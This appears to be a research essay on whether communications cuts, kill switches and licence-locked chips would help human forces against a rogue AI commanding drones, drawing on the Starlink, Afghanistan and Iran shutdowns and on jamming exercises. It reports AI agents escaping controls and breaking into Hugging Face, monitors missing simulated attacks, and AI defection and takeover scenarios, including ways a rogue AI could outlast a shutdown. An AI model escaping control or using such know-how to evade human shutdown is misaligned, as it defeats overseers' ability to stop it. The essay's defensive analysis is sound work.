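Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official could quickly and lawfully stop a rogue AI by cutting its power. They are considering a moderately dangerous AI running on known hardware. In a national emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and if the AI could move to other computers faster than officials could find it, even unlimited authority would be of little use.

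Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that a network cut can range from blocking one address to separating many networks. An escaped AI agent might require several broad measures at once. To choose among them, officials need to know where the incident began, which effective measure is least disruptive and who can carry it out. RAND's players lacked similar information a year earlier.

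Some American politicians have proposed laws requiring AI kill switches. Lloyd (2026) reported in September, in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, that the British government had rejected a call for a new "last-resort power" to shut down AI, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off".

A shut-off is most useful before an AI has spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that simple shutdown depends on people noticing the danger in time, reaching the components involved and stopping them without creating a greater hazard. OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, staff must now pause a suspicious agent unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI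 says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Monitoring can miss an attack, though. Of the 40 simulated attacks in Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

Other proposals would shut down the computers instead of the connections between them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats AI chips as the main place to intervene. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security for chips that would stop working without a valid licence. If the licences had to be renewed online, an internet shutdown would eventually stop the AI from running on those chips. It would also stop legitimate users' chips unless they had another way to renew.

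### From rogue software to armed machines

The AI in Vermeer's paper is mainly software spread across the world's computers. The paper mentions robots only briefly, for example as shielded machines that might survive an electromagnetic pulse. Robot Insurgency gives machines a larger role, but it treats drones and vehicles as targets of a cyberattack, not as military units with their own weapons, radios and supplies.

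This difference makes a global internet shutdown less useful against the hundred drones, which could still reach the depot by local radio. A local cut would also be easier than anything Vermeer considers, because the defenders could jam the drones' radios and isolate the depot without controlling carriers abroad. His doubts about shutting down the global internet are therefore weak evidence against local cuts.

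Gruetzemacher also proposes requiring robots to get regular authorisation from infrastructure that humans control, with hardware that prevents software from bypassing the check. This resembles an expiring arming permission, but a lapse would disable the whole robot instead of only its warhead. The human side would need a protected channel to keep its own robots working.

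## Whether a blackout hurts human commanders more than AI-operated forces

Vermeer judged an electromagnetic pulse by whether it would harm a rogue AI more than the people responding to it. A communications blackout has to pass the same test. AI-operated forces have never fought human ones, so the evidence comes from communications cuts that people imposed on one another, accidents, and exercises in which armies jam their own troops.

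### Nine cuts compared

| Cut | Who cut, and how selectively | Coordination hit | Effect on the target | Effect on the other side | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Government; nearly a blackout | Message exchange | Protests grew and spread across Cairo | Government lost control of the streets | Within a day |
| Russia's mobile networks, from May 2025 | Russian authorities; not selective | Remote control | Probably stopped some Ukrainian drones | Russians lost drone warnings and some shops could not sell medicines | None needed for drones with backups |
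| Starlink on Ukraine's front, July 2025 | Software failure; not selective | Remote control and message exchange | Ukraine flew without video and postponed operations | Effect on Russia unreported | Service returned after 2.5 hours |
| Red Sea cables, September 2025 | Damage at sea; not selective | Very little | Slower connections | No opposing side | Days to reroute, months to repair |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Taliban leader; blackout | Message exchange | Public lost phones, banking and flights | Taliban police fell back on radio and couriers | Reversed after 48 hours |
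| Iran, January to May 2026 | Government; nearly a blackout, then whitelists | Message exchange | Most people lost the global internet | Many officials also lost service in January | Exceptions in place within seven weeks |
| Russian forces in Ukraine, February 2026 | SpaceX, with Ukraine; selective | Remote control and message exchange | Long-range attacks on moving targets largely stopped; assaults slowed | Some unregistered Ukrainian terminals failed | Days for most units, about six months for the first signs of drone recovery |
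| Iran's armed units, March 2026 | American and Israeli bombing; selective | Message exchange | Smaller salvos, but firing lasted over five weeks | Kept their links, but some Iranian fire continued after the ceasefire | Planned before the war |
| Ukraine's Starshield drones, October 2026 | SpaceX, reportedly at the White House's request; selective | Remote control | Recorded hits fell 71% on the first day | Russia kept its links | Incomplete after six weeks |

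The selective cuts clearly hurt the side that lost its links. Blackouts gave the governments that ordered them no such clear advantage.

Forces took longest to adapt where pilots steered by live video, and needed hardly any time where units already had orders or a second way to navigate. This suggests that a blackout would hurt human commanders, who rely on live information, more than machines that do not. But in these cases people did most of the coordinating on both sides. Only Russia's mobile shutdowns targeted machines that could partly act alone, and the effect of those shutdowns is the hardest to detect.

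### What commanders use their links for

Commanders need links to see what is happening, decide what to do, persuade people to do it, and recall them afterwards.

A Ukrainian artilleryman quoted by Kuragina said live video from a drone let his unit open fire within three to five minutes of starting to watch a target. Without video, the crews wait for relayed coordinates, and their fire is slower and less accurate. Losing a link can also leave commanders misinformed about the battlefield. In early 2026, Russian commanders on the southern front were using maps that exaggerated their gains, according to Ukrainian intelligence sources cited by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

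Commanders would also find it harder to convince troops that their orders are real, because a soldier who hears an order over a poor radio link can't telephone headquarters to check it. Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) describes how the opposing force at the US Army's National Training Center exploits this. It trains AI on online videos of visiting commanders' speeches, then uses it to imitate their voices and give their troops fake orders. A rogue AI could do the same to human forces during a blackout.

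The hundred drones need much less communication. Each has a camera, and a drone that can choose targets might attack within seconds of seeing a truck, without sending a report or waiting for approval. Drones running the same software don't have to be persuaded either. If they already have their orders, a blackout could barely hinder them in the first hour while seriously hindering their human opponents.

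### Ukraine without Starlink

At 22:41 on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Arab News, 2025) reports that a failure in Starlink's own software had disconnected tens of thousands of users worldwide. Service returned across the front between about 00:35 and 01:05, according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025).

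Ukrainian crews kept fighting but could see less. Brovdi said they flew combat missions without video feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests he was exaggerating, at least for one night.

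The outage is weak evidence about which side would lose more in a longer blackout, because Russian troops were also using Starlink at the time and presumably lost it too. If the attackers had been drones with stored orders, only the Ukrainians would have lost their usual view of the battlefield. Brovdi reported another Starlink outage along the whole front that September, according to UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation*.

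The limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, are better evidence because they affected only one side. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite links above certain speeds. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds of 72 to 161 kilometres per hour, depending on the drone and the unit. Meduza reports that several operations failed on the first day and that the stricter limits began on the second.

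The open-source project Oko Hora recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment that first day than the previous month's average. One commander told reporters that his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in a single night, because slower drones are easier to shoot down. The fall in hits may be somewhat overstated, because it covers only one day and a crew without a video feed can't record proof of its hits.

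The restrictions weakened Ukraine's defence as well as its attacks. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) explains that pilots use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russian jet-powered drones, and a cap of 160 kilometres per hour halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. President Zelensky said the limits were hindering interceptions (PBS News, *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*, 2026). SpaceX told Ukraine that no restrictions were in place and blamed a technical issue.

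The limits ended on 24 October, but Zelensky announced on 12 November that they had returned. Military sources cited in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) said that by late November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Limits there would still affect Ukraine's strikes behind the Russian front.

As in February, the speed limits spared stationary dishes. A full blackout would have disconnected Ukraine's command posts as well as its drones.

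### Afghanistan's 48 hours offline

The Taliban's blackout is a rare case of a government cutting off its own officials almost completely. At 5 p.m. on 29 September 2025, the authorities shut down the national fibre-optic network, and mobile calls and text messages stopped with it. The UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people about the effects for its report *Out of reach* (2025).

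The police kept in touch by high-frequency (shortwave) radio and sent messengers on motorcycles. Shortwave signals can bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel thousands of kilometres without a cable or satellite. The police could still pass on orders, but neither method could replace the central database that officials needed to issue passports and identity cards. Geo News' *Error 404* (2025) reported that security staff in Kabul used walkie-talkies and that the banking system stopped. CBS News reported that air traffic control systems went offline.

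Many officials had no more warning than the public. When a journalist asked several departments for an explanation, they had only just learned of the cut. Rumours spread that American troops had landed at Bagram air base or that there had been a coup. Another journalist told UNAMA that some members of the Taliban authorities had tried to flee, and that others felt betrayed. This is one person's account, but it suggests that losing communications can quickly weaken loyalty. In an AI defection, soldiers who heard nothing from their government might conclude that it had already fallen.

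Service returned after 48 hours. Afghanistan International's *Taliban Interior Minister Fails To Reverse Internet Ban* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, had gone to Kandahar and failed to change the supreme leader's mind. According to Dawn's *Taliban leader’s speech lays bare ‘Kandahar vs Kabul’ divide* (2026), a BBC investigation later found that ministers in Kabul were thought to have restored the network against the leader's order. The Taliban's spokesman called the report "unfounded". Asia-Plus (2026), also citing the BBC, writes that the Kabul leadership wanted to keep the state's basic functions running.

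After the provincial cuts of mid-September, before the national blackout, the Taliban authorities in Kandahar reconnected important government offices, banks and customs posts with direct links, according to Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*. The Taliban seem to have imposed the national blackout without enough of these exceptions.

When they were insurgents, the Taliban ordered phone masts shut off at night, but after four years in government they struggled to cope with two days without a network. Running a country evidently takes more communication than fighting a guerrilla war. But nobody was attacking the Taliban during the blackout, so they gave up little by ending it. A government facing armed machines might accept the disruption for longer.

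### What AI-operated forces need their links for

The most capable AI models run on many processors in data centres, and a small drone can't carry that much hardware. Suppose the rogue model takes up 1 terabyte and each drone's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. The drone can then hold a model only about a sixtieth of the size. If communications were cut, the drone could still fly and attack, but it would lose access to the larger model that had planned the campaign. The drone's own model would probably be worse at detecting that a target was a decoy or that the plan had failed.

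The data centre is also a large building that can't move, so once it was isolated, human forces could attack it while its drones were getting no new orders. Khelemendyk (2026) reports in *Can Russia cut off Ukraine’s internet?* that Russia and Ukraine have already been knocking out each other's data-centre infrastructure.

Supplies are a larger weakness over a longer period. Molloy found in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. By then, more than 500 companies were making drones for Ukraine. A rogue AI that wanted to fight on that scale would have to order parts, schedule factories and direct trucks, nearly all of it over networks. Cutting those networks would leave it with the stocks it had already built up.

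Human forces also order their supplies over networks. During the Afghan blackout, a district hospital ran out of antibiotics and could not ask the provincial office for more. The staff sent people by motorcycle, which took hours or a full day. People can usually improvise such a workaround. A depot run by robots would need vehicles that could make the journey and somebody at the other end who would accept the order.

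All this assumes that the blackout also cuts the machines' own links. According to Molloy, drone radios commonly used two main bands around 900 megahertz in 2023, but drone makers have since spread them across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jammers along the front don't cover that whole range. Some drones also unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jamming can't affect. A model small enough to run at the depot could steer these fibre-optic drones throughout a radio blackout.

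### How armies perform when jammed

Human forces have long practice at fighting without contact, an advantage that machines may lack. Under delegated command, which Western armies call mission command, a commander sets the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. War on the Rocks traces American interest in the idea to the Prussian army of Helmuth von Moltke the Elder. The US military revived it after 2012 because central control had been too slow for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

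American units also prepare four layers of communication, called primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A battalion might use satellite internet first, then field radio, then shortwave, and finally a courier. An Army publication on DVIDS, the US military's media service, argues for keeping analogue equipment alongside digital systems in case of jamming.

Russian troops had not prepared well for losing Starlink, but many coped. Near Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian commanders said that assaults had declined for three to four days, according to Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances*. Elsewhere, OSW (2026) reported on 10 February, five days after the general switch-off, that the Russians were still advancing in Kostiantynivka and had partly regained the initiative in Kupiansk.

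Exercises show a similar effect. At the National Training Center in California, a full-time opposing force fights visiting brigades with real jammers, from backpack models to copies of powerful Russian systems. It has never needed to cut off a brigade's communications completely to gain an advantage, and its officers say it can't. Visiting brigades switch to a backup, but that may be a poor radio line, or a text chat in place of a live digital map. Decisions slow down and parts of the brigade move without coordinating, so the opposing force defeats them one at a time.

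Here the humans suffered the effect that a cut is meant to have on a rogue force. But the opposing force also loses links and seems much less troubled by it. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, said that the force sends information over all four layers all the time and trusts junior leaders to choose between them. One of its officers had fought eight to ten simulated battles a year for seven years. So practice appears to make a large difference, although the opposing force also knows the terrain and has more jammers than a normal brigade.

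In Ivy Mass, a spring 2026 exercise in Colorado, attackers used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 teams of hackers against a whole division. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reports that the attackers did better when they weakened the division's links than when they cut them. Soldiers who completely lost a link suspected jamming and looked for a way around it, while those with a poor link wasted time checking their own equipment.

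Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, adds that some of the interference came from small devices fitted into the vehicles' cables, which imitated the loss of satellite and mobile service. Units normally send two or three reports of overcoming interference during an exercise, but at Ivy Mass they sent hundreds. The reports show that soldiers found many workarounds, but not how well they would have fought with them. Neither exercise's account gives a figure for how much fighting power a jammed unit keeps.

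Weak jamming might affect machines differently than people. A drone's software can measure its signal every second, so it may detect interference sooner than a tired soldier would. But if the drone switches to stored orders only when its link fails completely, a link that barely works could keep it waiting for instructions that arrive too late. Defenders would have to know the drone's lost-link rule to choose between weakening the link and breaking it.

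### When the balance moves toward humans

Cutting communications shifts the balance toward the human forces only if they keep a larger share of their effectiveness than the machines do. Let *H* be the strength of the human forces before the cut and *A* the strength of the machines, and let *h* and *a* be the shares of effectiveness that each side keeps afterward. The ratio of human to machine strength changes from *H*/*A* to *hH*/*aA*, so it rises only when *h* is greater than *a*.

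A blackout that shifts the balance toward the humans may not be enough for them to win. If they start with half the machines' strength, *h* has to be more than twice *a* before they become the stronger side.

The values below are assumptions chosen to show how the answer can change over time, not estimates from any of the cases. Each cell gives *h* ÷ *a*, and a result above 1 favours the humans.

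| Assumed situation | First hour | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout; drones have stored orders but no resupply | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 |
| Blackout; drones have stored orders and control their own resupply | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Blackout; a distant data centre steers the drones | 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4.0 | 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6.0 | 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7.0 |
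| Selective cut; drones have stored orders but no resupply | 0.95 ÷ 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.95 ÷ 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.95 ÷ 0.2 = 4.8 |

In the first row, human commanders spend the first hour looking for working radios while the drones fly a preplanned raid. By the end of the first day, the commanders are sending orders by courier and landline, and some of the drones' targets have moved. After a month, the human side has repaired part of its network, and the drones have used up most of their warheads.

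The result for the first day is the least certain. If *h* were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the blackout would favour the machines, and if it were 0.7, it would favour the humans. Differences this small can't be settled from the cases. The fall in recorded hits after the Starshield limits would give an *h* of 0.29, but only for strikes that depended on fast drones and live video. Infantry in trenches would have kept a much larger share of their effectiveness.

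The columns also affect one another. Machines that are twice as strong relative to humans in the first hour could use that hour to destroy telephone exchanges, fuel stores and headquarters, which would reduce *h* for the rest of the month. A blackout that would help human forces after a month is no use if they lose on the first day. A blackout makes more sense if human forces can shelter during the worst hours, or if the drones are on the ground when it begins.

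### Changing the balance beforehand

Separate links for human commanders would raise *h*, especially in the first hour. They could include buried telephone lines, shortwave radios and couriers who know their routes. A printed list of passwords would let a soldier check that an order was real without using a network. Units would have to practise these methods regularly, as the opposing force in California does.

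A backup also has to fail independently of the main system. Khelemendyk's newsroom in Kyiv keeps a Starlink terminal in case its cables or electricity fail, but the Starshield limits reminded the staff that somebody else can restrict Starlink too. NATO armies are now looking for their own alternatives (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). A second satellite network would not help after a defection if the same AI systems managed both networks.

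Armies can also respond to unreliable links by making their machines more autonomous. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is a mix of communication channels and autonomous drones, since building its own satellite network would take years. This is sensible against Russia, but if the drones later defected, their greater autonomy would raise *a* and make a cut less useful.

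Making machines depend on renewed permission would lower *a*. If permission to arm a warhead lapsed after 30 minutes, as in the earlier example, only the 40 drones already in the air could attack. If every drone counts equally, *a* in the first hour falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the ratio in the first row of the table rises from 0.5 to 1.25. But the human side's own drones need permission too. If a blackout disarmed them and *h* fell to 0.2, the ratio would be only about 0.6. Loyal machines would therefore need a protected channel for renewals.

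Human control of resupply matters most after the first few days. Suppose the rogue force would normally use 20 warheads a day, or 600 in a month. With 100 warheads at the depot and no deliveries, it can make at most a sixth of those attacks, so *a* for the month can't exceed 0.17. With 400 warheads, it could make two-thirds of them. If *h* is 0.7, *h*/*a* is at least 4.2 with the smaller stock but could be as low as 1.05 with the larger one. Armies prefer to keep large stocks near the front because an enemy may cut their supply lines. Storing most of the warheads elsewhere, under human guard, would make a communications cut more effective after a defection, but in an ordinary war it would leave the drones short of ammunition whenever deliveries were late.
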